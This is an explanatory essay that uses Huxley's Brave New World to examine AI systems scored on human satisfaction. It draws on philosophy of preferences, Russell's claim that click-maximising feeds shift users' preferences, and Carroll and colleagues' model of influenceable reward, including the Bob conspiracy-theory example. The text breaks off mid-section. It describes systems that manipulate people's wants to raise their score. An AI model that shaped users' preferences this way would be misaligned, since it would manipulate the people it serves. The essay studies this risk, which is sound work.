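# Brave New World and AI That Satisfies People by Shaping Them

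## How Huxley's World State keeps people content, and why AI researchers cite it

*Brave New World* (1932) is a novel by the English writer Aldous Huxley about a world government that keeps nearly all its citizens content, largely by shaping them to want what it supplies. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want or ought to want, cite the novel as an example of one way their work could go wrong. If engineers instruct a very capable system to make people happy, win their approval, or satisfy as many of their stated preferences as it can, the system might cure diseases and build houses. It might also change people so that they are pleased with whatever they already have, which would also satisfy its instructions.

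In her introduction to the novel, Margaret Atwood compares it with George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), whose rulers rely on brutality and torture, and calls Huxley's version "a different and softer form of totalitarianism". This difference explains why alignment researchers cite Huxley. A machine that terrorized people would score badly on any measure of how pleased they are, but the World State would score extremely well, even though most readers recoil from it.

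### The World State as a working system

The story takes place in A.D. 2540, which the World State calls A.F. 632 because it counts years from Henry Ford's introduction of the Model T in 1908. Ten Controllers govern two billion people. Readers learn how the system works mostly from two officials who defend it: the Director of the London hatchery, who gives students a tour, and Mustapha Mond, the Controller for Western Europe.

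In the history lesson Mond gives in the novel, the state first tried compulsion. After a nine-year war and an economic collapse, the law required everyone to consume a fixed amount each year to support industry. Huge numbers of people refused. The authorities machine-gunned eight hundred "Simple Lifers" at Golders Green and gassed two thousand "culture fans" at the British Museum, but eventually concluded that force did not work. They turned to what Mond calls "the slower but infinitely surer methods" of growing embryos outside the womb, conditioning infants and teaching children in their sleep. These methods made people want the things the law had tried to force them to buy.

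The World State grows every citizen in a bottle and begins shaping them there for their caste and work. There are five castes, with Alphas at the top and Epsilons at the bottom. Each Alpha or Beta egg produces one embryo, but technicians treat the eggs of the three lower castes so that each buds into eight to ninety-six identical embryos, with seventy-two a good average. They then give the embryos less oxygen the lower their caste, which harms the brain first. They also prepare embryos for particular jobs. Future workers in the tropics pass through alternating hot and cool tunnels, with hard X-rays in the cool ones, and leave their bottles with a horror of cold. For future rocket engineers, the staff slow the flow of nourishment while the embryo is upright and double it while it is upside down, so that they will be happiest doing repairs on their heads. The Director tells his students that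 the secret of happiness and virtue is "liking what you've got to do".

Infants get cruder treatment. Nurses put eight-month-old Deltas in front of picture books and bowls of roses, let them crawl up and take hold, then set off sirens and electrify the floor. After two hundred such lessons, the children will hate books and flowers for life. The students understand why the state wants them to hate books, which waste a labourer's time and might undo some of the conditioning. When one student asks about the flowers, the Director gives an answer that is probably the most useful passage in the novel for the present subject. About a century earlier, planners had conditioned the lower castes to love flowers so that they would keep travelling to the countryside and use up transport. They did travel, but they bought nothing else, because a landscape is free. Planners now condition the masses to hate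 the country but love country sports, all of which need elaborate equipment. Within a few generations, the state created a desire and then removed it, both times to make people consume what the economy needed them to.

The World State uses lessons during sleep where shocks are too blunt. Early experimenters failed to teach facts this way. One boy could recite a sentence about the Nile being the longest river in Africa but could not say which river was the longest. The method works for attitudes because they don't require understanding. Beta children hear a soft voice telling them that Alphas work too hard, that Gammas are stupid, and that it is nice to be a Beta. The lesson is repeated a hundred and twenty times a night, three nights a week, for thirty months. Other voices whisper about the joys of flying and new clothes, which Huxley describes as "adapting future demand to future industrial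 supply". The Director boasts that these suggestions become the adult's mind too, "the mind that judges and desires and decides". When adult citizens call life good, the state has therefore had a large part in forming that judgment.

Adult life contains little to disturb the result. Mond believes that strong feeling arises in the interval between a desire and its satisfaction, so the state shortens the interval. When he asks his students about their longest wait, one boy admits he once waited nearly four weeks for a girl. The state has abolished families and marriage, and its sleep lessons have made promiscuity a social duty, so that no single person can matter enough to be a serious loss. People treat any remaining unhappiness with soma, a drug with no hangover. They take half a gramme for a half-holiday, a gramme for a weekend, and three for what Mond calls "a dark eternity on the moon".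 He also calls soma "Christianity without tears", because it makes people patient and forgiving with no moral effort. A compulsory monthly treatment floods the body with adrenalin, and Mond recommends it as the complete physiological equivalent of fear and rage, without any real danger. In *Brave New World Revisited* (1958), Huxley described the arrangement as "servitude made acceptable by regular doses of chemically induced happiness".

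The state also removes things that might lead people to want something different. It has closed the museums, blown up monuments and suppressed every book published before A.F. 150. Mond keeps a Bible locked in his safe and knows Shakespeare by heart, but he bans *Othello* because it is old and beautiful and "we don't want people to be attracted by old things". The state conditions citizens to hate solitude and schedules their lives so that they can almost never be alone. Mond, once a good physicist, says that the state keeps science "most carefully chained and muzzled" and lets researchers work only on the most immediate problems, since any real discovery could upset a social order that depends on nothing changing.

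Some people still turn out discontented. Bernard Marx, a specialist in sleep-teaching, is too short for his caste and resents it. His friend Helmholtz Watson writes propaganda verses and wishes he had something to say. Mond sends both to islands, to live among others who he says have become "too self-consciously individual to fit into community-life". The punishment is mild, and Mond tells Helmholtz that he almost envies him. He adds that without so many islands the state would presumably have to use the lethal chamber. David Bradshaw, in another introduction to the novel, points out that the state also keeps riot police in reserve. Contentment is therefore nearly universal partly because the state removes discontented people.

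### Mond's formula and the state's two trials

In chapter 16 Mond explains this to Bernard, Helmholtz and John, a young man the others call the Savage. John grew up outside the World State, on a reservation in New Mexico, where he learned from reading Shakespeare. Nobody has shaped his wants. Mond tells him that people are happy: "they get what they want, and they never want what they can't ..."

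The World State keeps people content both by giving them what they want and by limiting what they want. It provides plentiful goods, good health, youthful bodies until death, easy sex and soma. It also shapes people's desires, so that an Epsilon never longs for an Alpha's work and nobody misses marriage, religion or tragic drama. Suppose a person wants ten things and has six of them, and contentment is measured as the share of wants met, which is 6/10. Providing two more of those things raises the score to 8/10. Reducing the person's wants to the six things they already have raises it to 6/6 without producing anything more.

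The phrase "can't get" is somewhat misleading, because much of what citizens cannot get is what the Controllers have chosen not to give them. Mond admits that the state could easily cut the lower castes' working day to three or four hours, and that the Inventions Office is full of labour-saving plans he declines to use. It is debatable whether such a government aims at happiness or uses happiness as a means to stability.

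Mond has evidence of a sort, because the state once tested the alternatives. John asks why the hatcheries, which can make anyone they like, don't make everybody a top-grade Alpha. Mond answers that in A.F. 473 the Controllers cleared Cyprus of its inhabitants, settled it with 22,000 specially prepared Alphas, gave them all the farm and factory equipment and left them alone. The Alphas farmed the land badly, went on strike in every factory, and schemed to get or keep the better jobs. Within six years they were fighting a civil war. After it had killed 19,000 of them, the survivors voted unanimously to ask the Controllers to govern again. Mond's explanation is that an Alpha would go mad doing an Epsilon's work, whereas an Epsilon doesn't find it a sacrifice.

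The other trial concerned leisure. More than a century and a half before the conversation, the state put all of Ireland on a four-hour working day, compared with the seven and a half hours the lower castes work in Mond's time. Unrest and a large rise in soma consumption followed. Mond says people "felt constrained to take a holiday" from their three and a half extra hours of leisure. He uses the results of both trials to defend a population shaped like an iceberg, with eight-ninths below the waterline and one-ninth above, and insists that the people below are happier.

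The literary scholar John Farrell (2023), in *Aldous Huxley and the Rebels against Happiness*, takes the trials as signs that the regime has learned by experiment how little human quality it can preserve without destroying happiness. This is a fair account of what Mond believes, but the trials are weak experiments even within the fiction. The only witness is Mond, whose policy they support, and he mentions no comparison group. Both trials also changed people's circumstances while leaving their wants much as the state had made them. The Alphas on Cyprus had been raised for responsible work, but most of the work on the island was presumably dull. The Irish were used to long hours and had no preparation for filling free time. The trials support the narrower claim that better circumstances alone may not make people content when their wants and circumstances are badly matched. The Controllers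 took this as a reason to keep adjusting the wants.

Mond treats rising soma consumption in Ireland as a symptom of unhappiness. An official who measured only how much bliss people felt could have read the same figures as a success.

### Objectives, rewards and ratings

Designers of AI systems face a more literal version of Mond's problem of what to count. A system's *objective* is whatever they set it to achieve, stated precisely enough for a computer to tell better results from worse. The objective is often a *reward function*, a rule that gives a number to what the system does. A program learning a board game might receive 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and training makes the moves that led to high scores more likely. In a task with many steps, training pushes up the total reward, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where r₁ is the reward at the first step and r_T the reward at the last.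 If the designers value something that the rule leaves out, training does nothing to protect it.

Nobody knows how to write such a rule for a helpful answer, let alone for a good life, so designers often use people's reactions as the score. A *satisfaction measure* is any signal they treat as a sign that people are pleased, such as a rating, a click, a survey answer about happiness or a count of stated preferences met.

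*Learning from human ratings*, which engineers usually call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a widespread way to train chatbots with such a signal. Commonly, a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Engineers use many such choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer. That model can score new answers without a person present. Its scores become the chatbot's reward, and training shifts the chatbot toward answers that score well. Much of the time this works as intended, because people tend to approve of answers that help them.

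Aligning AI involves more than getting people's approval. Researchers disagree about whether AI should act as people want or as they ought to want, and about whose wants should count. The World State makes this problem clearer because it shapes its citizens' wants and then satisfies them almost perfectly.

In Huxley's dormitories, the voice under the pillow forms the minds that will later judge the state. A chatbot could do something similar on a small scale, since the people who rate it have just read what it wrote. The AI case differs in that no engineer has to act as Mond and decide that people should want less, or want other things. If outputs that left people easier to please earned higher scores, training would favour those outputs without anyone intending it.

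The comparison comes down to the second half of Mond's formula, and whether a system scored on human satisfaction could raise its score more easily by reducing people's wants than by meeting them. In the novel, reducing wants takes hatcheries, electrified floors and thirty months of whispering for a single lesson. An AI system that talks with people every day might do this more easily, or might turn out to have very little influence on what they want. The score alone doesn't distinguish between meeting wants and reducing them.

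## Two ways to satisfy a want: change the world or change the person

Mond's formula closely resembles preference utilitarianism, the theory that an action is morally good if it produces the greatest overall satisfaction of preferences. Many people find this theory attractive because it seems to defer to what others want. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* likens it to the Golden Rule and argues that it respects autonomy better than a theory that maximizes happiness, under which it is easier to imagine officials dragging unwilling people into pleasure chambers.

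Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* defines satisfaction in this theory as just a match between a preference and the world. If a woman prefers that her brother be safe, and he is, her preference is satisfied even if she doesn't know it or feel anything about it.

An action can make a person's preferences match the world by changing either the world or the preferences. If Ann has a banana and wants an apple, someone can give her an apple or get her to prefer the banana. In Zinke's harsher example, Ben is starving, and someone can give him food or get him to want to die. Preference utilitarians nearly always have the first method in mind. But the theory as stated ranks actions only by how much preference satisfaction results, and both methods can produce the same amount, so anyone who thinks Ben should get the food needs a further reason.

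The philosopher Zinke thinks people should sometimes try to change each other's preferences. If your teenage daughter longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that no lessons will improve, Zinke thinks you should try to interest her in painting, sports or perhaps punk. Or suppose a couple can afford only one honeymoon, and he wants the sea while she wants the mountains. They can't both be satisfied unless one of them comes to want something else. Ordinary cases like these make it hard to defend a rule that we should only ever satisfy the wants people already have.

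The natural objection is that people also have preferences about their preferences. The daughter may want to be a pop star and also want nobody to talk her out of it. Zinke replies that one should then change the second wish before the first. If a still higher wish protects the second, one should start with that, and if there is no highest wish, one should change them all at once. She admits that this doesn't work for a preference that this very preference be left alone, because changing it would violate it. Even then, gains elsewhere could outweigh the one violation.

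Many readers will find this reply unfair, since the daughter objects until she is changed. That reaction seems sound, but it assumes that her earlier wants still matter after she has lost them. A theory that counts only whether a person's present wants are met gives those earlier wants no weight.

Zinke then describes a "preference adjustment machine", which deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and creates the strongest possible preference for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the person passionately wants it to be even. If everyone were plugged in, they would all want the world exactly as it is, and preference satisfaction would be at its maximum. Zinke calls this a "brave new world". Under the theory, we would therefore be obliged to plug everyone in. Zinke finds this counterintuitive and says the rest of her paper won't interest readers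 who don't.

She proposes a repair, the Preference Principle, under which we should satisfy people's actual preferences first and change them only when satisfying them is impossible. It gives the right answers about the daughter and the machine, but she can find no justification for it within preference utilitarianism. The obvious reasons for it concern a person's autonomy, or being the author of one's own wants, and neither fits naturally into a theory that values only satisfied preferences.

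### A budget of 100

The word "impossible" in the Preference Principle also leaves more room than it seems to, because what is possible usually depends on a budget.

Suppose ten people each want a good that costs 40, and an official has 100 to spend. The official can buy the good for only two of them. Now suppose that changing one person's want costs 5, and meeting the new want costs another 5. The official can then satisfy all ten people for 100, but none of them gets what they first wanted.

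| What the official does | Spent | People satisfied | People who got what they first wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the good for as many as possible | 80 | 2 | 2 |
| Buys it for two, then changes as many others as the money allows | 100 | 4 | 2 |
| Changes everyone | 100 | 10 | 0 |

The Preference Principle recommends the middle row if "impossible" means "beyond the budget". An official scored only on the number of satisfied people would choose the bottom row.

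Let *c* be the cost of meeting the old want, *a* the cost of changing it and *b* the cost of meeting the new one. Changing people is the cheaper way to satisfy them whenever *a* + *b* < *c*. In the example, 5 + 5 is less than 40, so changing people costs a quarter as much as meeting the old want.

In Zinke's reply, preferences about preferences, such as a person's wish not to be changed, count as one more cost. If removing that wish costs another 5 per person, the total rises to 15 a head, and the official can satisfy six people for 90, still three times as many as buying the good would satisfy.

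The strength of wants matters too. If the old want has strength *s* and the new one strength *w*, changing people gives more satisfaction per unit of money only when *w*/(*a* + *b*) is greater than *s*/*c*. With the costs above, the two methods tie if the old want is four times as strong as the new one, so replacing a want with a much weaker one might give less satisfaction for the money. But an official who can choose what people want may also be able to set how strongly they want it, as Zinke's machine does.

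The inequality doesn't depend on whether *c* is high because the good is scarce or because the official has decided to keep it scarce. Mond could easily shorten the lower castes' working day but chooses not to, so much of what is "impossible" in his state is a matter of policy. An official who sets the budget could fully obey the Preference Principle and still change nearly everyone.

### Parfit's drug

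These sums assume that satisfying any want is good for the person who has it, however the want arose. Parfit (1984) argues against this in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. He imagines offering to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful in itself. The desire becomes painful if you go an hour without satisfying it, but you never will, because he will give you ample supplies of the drug. You will spend the rest of each day as you do now.

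Parfit uses the case against what he calls Summative theories. These assign a positive number to each of a person's fulfilled desires and a negative number to each unfulfilled one, with larger numbers for stronger desires, and then add up the numbers. Suppose, using invented figures, that your unfulfilled wish not to be an addict counts for −1,000 over your life and each morning's fulfilled craving counts for +5. After forty years, or 14,600 mornings, the cravings have added 73,000. A Summative theory implies that Parfit has done you a great favour, which he finds implausible.

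Parfit considers ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have. This would exclude the addict's cravings for the drug, but a person in great pain also has an intense desire not to be in that state, and would prefer not to have that desire. If we ignored it, we would have to say that great pain cannot be bad for anyone. Parfit favors what he calls Global theories, which count only a person's preferences about their life, or some part of it, considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become an addict, and if he addicted you anyway, you would prefer to be cured. The morning cravings no longer count separately, because you took them into account when you formed those preferences.

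Global theories explain what is wrong with the drug, but they work much less well against the World State. Parfit's addict regrets what happened because she still has the judgment she had before the injection. The Beta children learn in their sleep that it is nice to be a Beta, and this changes the judgment they grow up with. So if they were asked which whole life they prefer, they would choose the one they have.

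One could ask instead what they would have preferred if nobody had conditioned them. Parfit argues against relying on only one set of preferences. Suppose he stays home to read *King Lear* and is glad all evening that he did, but would also have been glad if he had gone to a party. If we judge by the preferences he ends up with, each choice would be better than the other. Parfit's solution is to compare the preferences he would have in each alternative and favour the alternative that would fulfil the strongest. If he would be mildly glad about the party and very glad about the play, the play gives him the better evening. By this test, if Huxley's conditioned Beta is very glad of her life and her unconditioned counterpart would be only mildly glad of hers, the conditioned life is better.

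Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, accepts this kind of conclusion. He imagines a billionaire who offers to move you to a city you don't like, with friends and a career you don't want, and to give you a pill that will gradually make you want all of it and stop missing your old life. You will end up with far more of your desires fulfilled than if you refuse. Heathwood says he wouldn't contemplate accepting, but he thinks the new life would be better for him. He finds that the alternative, judging both lives by the desires you have now, goes wrong in everyday cases. It implies that someone who has no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine, but would love it if they did, is better off sticking with a usual dinner that barely excites them. He concludes that refusing a better life may not be irrational, and leaves open what would make the refusal rational.

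Heathwood also defends the Summative view against Parfit's drug example. He doubts that anyone could strongly want the injection, and still want it while knowingly receiving it, without getting any pleasure from it. On Parfit's own account, an experience is pleasant if you want it while having it. If the injections are pleasant and harmless, Heathwood argues, they resemble a daily coffee that a friend has taught you to like, and the word "addiction" prejudices us against them. He compares your regret to the guilt that someone with a severe religious upbringing feels about innocent pleasures. This is a good defence of the Summative view, but Mond could also use it to defend soma, which is pleasant, always available and regretted by hardly anyone.

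The online essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* gives a reason to refuse the billionaire. It starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Arneson, in which a man who loves his spouse, philosophy and mountain biking can take a pill that replaces these attachments with others that are easier to satisfy. People misjudge their own good, often by neglecting feelings they have now or will have later. According to the essay, the man who refuses the pill does not make this mistake, because the new attitudes will exist only if he takes it, so his refusal lets down nobody who has them.

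This suggests counting satisfied wants differently. The essay favours "preference-affecting" views, which value satisfying the preferences people already have but are neutral about creating new preferences and satisfying those. On the simplest version, which counts only the wants people had before the official acted, the bottom row of the table scores zero out of ten instead of ten out of ten, and the official does best to buy the good for two people. The unfamiliar dinner is a problem for this version, because the diner enjoys the food without having wanted it beforehand. One could reply that the diner already wanted enjoyable meals and has just learned of a new one. How well this reply works depends on whether we can tell discovering what satisfies an old want from replacing that want. Preference-affecting views also protect whatever wants people happen to have at the start, and hardship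 may have shaped those too.

### Wants that shrink to fit

Philosophers call a want an *adaptive preference* when it has shrunk or shifted to fit what a person can get. The term comes from the social theorist Jon Elster, whose book *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its example from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In the title chapter (2016 edition), he says that a utilitarian would see no loss of welfare in keeping the grapes from a fox who thinks them sour. But the fox thinks so only because he is convinced he can't have them, so it is odd to use his preferences to justify not giving him any.

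Richard Holton's preface to the later edition of Elster's book sets out two objections to utilitarianism that follow from this. The first is that if people's wants adapted without limit, anything we did would satisfy them, so telling us to satisfy them would give no guidance. In the budget example, this is the case where *a* and *b* are both zero and the official gets ten out of ten by doing nothing. The second is that the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well he makes do without them.

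Elster's fox once wanted the grapes, but the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worry more about people whom deprivation has taught to expect little. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, a study of young people who had rejected higher education, describes their concern as being about self-abnegation and how deprivation distorts people's reports of how well they are doing. Sen and Nussbaum respond by considering both what people value and what they have reason to value.

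Nussbaum's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* gives examples from India. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. She didn't protest, because she thought this was how things were and would be. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme came, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they protested to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor, and their discontent went "way up". An official who surveyed their satisfaction before and after would probably have recorded the programme as a failure.

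The programme also changed what the women wanted, and Nussbaum reports that critics accuse feminists who do this of brainwashing. She looks for a position between two extremes. Subjective welfarism treats all existing preferences as equal, so it gives no ground for criticizing Jayamma's wages as long as she accepts them. What Nussbaum calls platonism treats people's desires as irrelevant to what is good for them, which is too disdainful of their experience. She starts from a list of things every person should be able to do and be, argues for it independently of people's desires, and gives those desires a limited supporting role. She points out, for instance, that the women are happy with the changes and would not choose to go back.

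The women's unwillingness to go back is a weak argument on its own, because few graduates of Huxley's dormitories would choose to go back either. A better contrast, which Nussbaum does not draw, is how the two changes worked. From her account, it seems the women learned true things, such as that their water was unsafe, and made new demands as a result. Huxley's sleep lessons worked only when the children didn't have to understand what they heard.

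Elster needed a similar distinction for a different reason, which is that people sometimes sensibly decide to want less. Holton mentions Stoic and Buddhist strategies for doing this and counts them as rational. Elster approves of such "character planning" but condemns the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Other philosophers think he condemned too much. Sandven's *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (1999) argues that adjusting one's wants to what one can achieve need not conflict with autonomy or rationality.

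Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three ways in which Elster tries to separate the Stoic from the fox and thinks that none succeeds:

- Elster calls the fox's change "purely causal", but the Stoic's change has causes as well.
- He calls it unconscious, but so is the growth of most ordinary wants, such as hunger.
- He says that a drive produced it, whereas the Stoic's change came from a preference about preferences. But someone may have instilled that higher preference. Colburn borrows the example of a wife whose upbringing has made her want to have only obedient desires, and who suppresses her reluctance to wash the dishes.

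The wife is also a problem for Zinke's hierarchy, where a person's highest wishes have the final word until somebody alters them.

Colburn's own test is whether an influence is *covert*, meaning that it explains a person's want only as long as they don't know that it does. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film and the audience comes out wanting some. They believe they want it because it is nice. Once they learn about the frames, they must either find their own reasons for wanting it or disown the craving. The fox is in the same position, because he can't keep believing the grapes are sour once he knows he believes it only because they are out of reach. The Stoic's influence on his own wants isn't covert, because he knows what he is doing and why.

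The test catches much of what alarms people about advertising and manipulation. It fits the World State less well, because the Director explains the sleep lessons to his students in some detail and they remain devoted to the results. They can also give reasons, such as that Alphas work too hard, but they learned those reasons from the sleep lessons. Similarly, a Delta's horror of flowers could survive a full explanation of the sirens and shocks that caused it. There is little need to hide an influence that gives people their reasons for approving of it.

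### People made with chosen wants

In the cases so far, somebody wants one thing and ends up wanting another. The World State does much of its work before its citizens want anything at all, so an Epsilon never wishes to be an Alpha and doesn't need to be talked out of it.

This answers several of the objections above. An embryo has no preference that its preferences be left alone. The Preference Principle gives priority to satisfying actual preferences, and the state satisfies an Epsilon's actual preferences, which it made easy to satisfy. He regrets nothing, so he prefers his life as a whole. Unlike the fox, he has not given up wanting anything.

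Zinke notes in a footnote that her machine could raise total satisfaction further by creating new people to have preferences. Suppose it costs 5 to raise someone with a want that costs 5 to meet. The official could ignore the original ten people and spend the 100 on ten newcomers, who would all be satisfied. The number of satisfied people rises from two to ten, though that is only half of the twenty people. Once the first ten have died, everyone left is satisfied, without the official having changed anybody's mind.

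Preference-affecting views still rule out part of this. If creating a satisfied preference has no value, the official gets no credit for the newcomers, and the two people who could have had the good have a complaint. But these views also give no reason to object on the newcomers' behalf, and if creating them left the original ten no worse off, then on the simplest version nothing would be wrong.

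The objections that still hold don't depend on anyone's earlier wants. Parfit describes Objective List theories, on which some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. The good things might include knowledge and the development of one's abilities, and the bad things might include being manipulated or deprived of liberty. On such a theory, the state harms an Epsilon when it cuts the embryo's oxygen, because it takes away abilities he would otherwise have had. The drawback, which Nussbaum saw in platonism, is that we must tell a contented man he is badly off by a standard he doesn't share.

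Parfit finds a mixed view appealing, on which what is good for someone is having things like knowledge and mutual love while strongly wanting them. Having them without wanting them, or wanting them without having them, may be worth little or nothing. Reading Shakespeare to an Epsilon who has no desire for it would then do him little or no good. The state did wrong by making a man for whom such things could never be good.

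One reply from preference utilitarians is that the objection confuses the share of wants met with the amount of satisfaction. Suppose an Epsilon has six wants, all met, and an Alpha has forty, thirty of them met. The Epsilon has the larger share met, 100 per cent against 75, but if each met want counts +1 and each unmet want −1, the Epsilon scores 6 and the Alpha 20. Counted this way, the theory gives no general reason to make people with few wants, and often gives a reason not to. It doesn't rule out making people with a great many wants that are easy to meet, which is closer to Zinke's machine than to Huxley's lower castes.

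They can also appeal to indirect reasons. The online essay on replaceable desires grants that overriding people's consent tends to lead to worse outcomes and undermines trust and cooperation, and that these are probably good reasons in practice. They count for less here, because an embryo has no consent to override. The remaining reason is doubt about whoever chooses the wants. The planners who made the lower castes love flowers and then hate them were trying to adjust consumption, not to improve the children's lives.

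Perhaps the best reply is that if a person is going to exist anyway, in a world with limited goods, it seems kinder to give them wants that the world can meet. It would be cruel to deliberately raise a child to crave what it could never have, and most parents try to do the reverse. Mond's story about Cyprus supports this, since the Alphas there were miserable partly because nobody had fitted them to farm work. The reply is strong when whoever shapes the child can't change the world's limits. It is much weaker in Huxley's state, where the Controllers set both the wants and the limits, and withhold labour-saving inventions while they breed people who won't mind the work.

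## When a system scored on satisfaction gains by changing people

The official with a budget of 100 satisfied the most people by changing what all ten wanted. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, raised the same possibility for machines in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping control of very capable AI. If a machine's task is to satisfy human preferences and it can also change them, it may make them easier to satisfy.

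Russell's example was social media. Talking about the book on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he said that companies design the algorithms that choose what users see to maximize clicks. "They're trying to turn you into predictable clickers", he said, and he thinks the algorithms do it "by gradually modifying your preferences" rather than by showing people more of what they already like, as one would expect. People at the extremes of a political spectrum are apparently easier to predict. The review *Summary of Stuart Russell's new book Human Compatible* explains that this would matter because a system can more reliably offer predictable users something they will click on.

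Training on a month's clicks would favour any kind of post that raised clicks, whether it informed, entertained or changed people, so a system could change people without "trying" to.

Russell proposes building machines on three principles, which the reader's summary *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?* quotes from the book. The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell thinks this uncertainty would lead the machine to ask permission and to let people switch it off. But it doesn't obviously solve the problem of machines changing people. If the machine altered what someone wanted, that person would then behave like someone who was getting what they wanted, and the machine would use that behaviour as evidence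 of their preferences.

According to the same summary, Russell answers that the machine should aim at the preferences themselves instead of a signal that stands in for them. The summary's writer doesn't see how this would work. Aiming at preferences would rule out some cheating, such as a robot pressing its own approval button. It would help less where the machine has really changed what people prefer, because it would then be satisfying real preferences.

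*Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*, a review of the book, reports that Russell also asks whether it would ever make sense for someone who prefers A to choose to prefer B instead. Usually it wouldn't, which suggests that people's current preferences should decide whether anyone may change them. But an instruction to satisfy "human preferences" doesn't specify whether that means people's preferences before or after the machine acts.

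### Putting the person into the model

Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, described this gap mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024).

They begin with the standard model of a machine making a series of decisions, the *Markov decision process*. It consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward function that scores each step. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy earns the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, H, the *horizon*. The reward function never changes, which suits a game with a fixed goal, such as chess.

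Carroll and colleagues add the person's *cognitive state*, θ, to the model. It includes everything about the person that affects how they score events, such as their preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function. The transition probability becomes T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), the probability of the next state of the world, s, and of the person, θ, given their current states and the system's action, a. A single action can now change the world, the person or both.

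In this model, the same event can get different scores from the same person at different times, so "maximize the score" no longer picks out one best policy. Designers have to specify which version of the person does the scoring. Let r₁(θ) be the score that a person in state θ would give to step 1, and let θ₁ be the person's state as that step begins. Three objectives matter most here:

- *Real-time reward* scores each step by the person as they are at that step, and adds up the scores: r₁(θ₁) + r₂(θ₂) + … + r_H(θ_H).
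- *Final reward* scores every step by the person as they are at the end: r₁(θ_end) + r₂(θ_end) + … + r_H(θ_end).
- *Myopic reward* looks only at the next step, scored by the person as they are now.

The paper also compares objectives that rely on earlier preferences or restrict influence, which have problems of their own.

Treating the person as part of the world, with a single reward function that depends on their condition, doesn't by itself avoid this choice. Carroll and colleagues argue that the most natural way to do this scores each step by the person at that step, which is real-time reward, so the designers would have chosen real-time reward without noticing.

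They also define when an objective encourages a system to change people. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if, under every best policy for it, the person's cognitive state follows a different course than it would have if the system had done nothing. In symbols, P(θ-path | π*) ≠ P(θ-path | π_noop) for every best policy π*, where θ-path is the course of the person's cognitive state and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing.

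The definition doesn't require the system to intend anything, so side effects count. It also covers good influence, such as that of an effective tutoring program. Its weak point is the baseline, which is what counts as the system doing nothing. A news feed has to show something, and the paper acknowledges that the baseline in its model of a feed is somewhat arbitrary.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

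In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and if the system later does nothing, he goes back to his old self. The original Bob rates being left alone at +10 and being shown the theories at −100. Once converted, he rates being left alone at −100 and being shown more at +100.

Under real-time reward, the original Bob scores the first push, at −100. The converted Bob scores every later one, at +100.

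| Horizon | Total if the system never pushes | Total if it always pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

Over H steps, never pushing earns 10H and always pushing earns 100H − 200, so pushing earns more from the third step on. Making Bob's objection stronger only delays this. If the original Bob scored the first push at −1,000, pushing would earn more from the thirteenth step. In Parfit's example, enough mornings of satisfied craving outweighed the addict's regret in the same way.

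A defender of real-time reward could say that if these scores are right, Bob is better off converted, and that if the original Bob finds conversion so terrible, he should object more strongly the longer it will last. Carroll and colleagues answer that this lets the original Bob choose his scores to outweigh those of his later self. The converted Bob could do the same, and the two would keep giving more extreme scores forever. They also point out that adding the scores together assumes that both Bobs use the same scale, which is disputed. Real-time reward could still be the right objective, but someone has to argue for it.

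Whether the influence is bad can't be judged from the scores alone. The paper's appendix gives a different example with the same scores as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once energized, she scores a nudge at +100. Many people would approve of the nudge, although the paper adds that it might be paternalistic. Any objective that uses only the scores must treat Diana and Bob alike.

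Bob ends up wanting what the system gives him, but another example in the appendix is closer to soma. A person scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Influence puts them in a state where they score being left alone at 25 and further influence at 20. Leaving them alone returns them to the first state. In both states they would rather be left alone, by 5 points. Over three steps, leaving them alone earns 15, while influencing them twice and then leaving them alone earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Real-time reward therefore favours influence at every step but the last, even though the person never wants it, because the influenced person scores both options higher.

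### Why learning from human ratings resembles final reward

Real-time reward counts the original Bob's objection once, while final reward counts it only if he is still the original Bob at the end. Final reward therefore favors pushing even with a horizon of a single step, because doing nothing leaves the original Bob, who gives a score of 10, while pushing creates a converted Bob, who looks back on the push and gives it 100.

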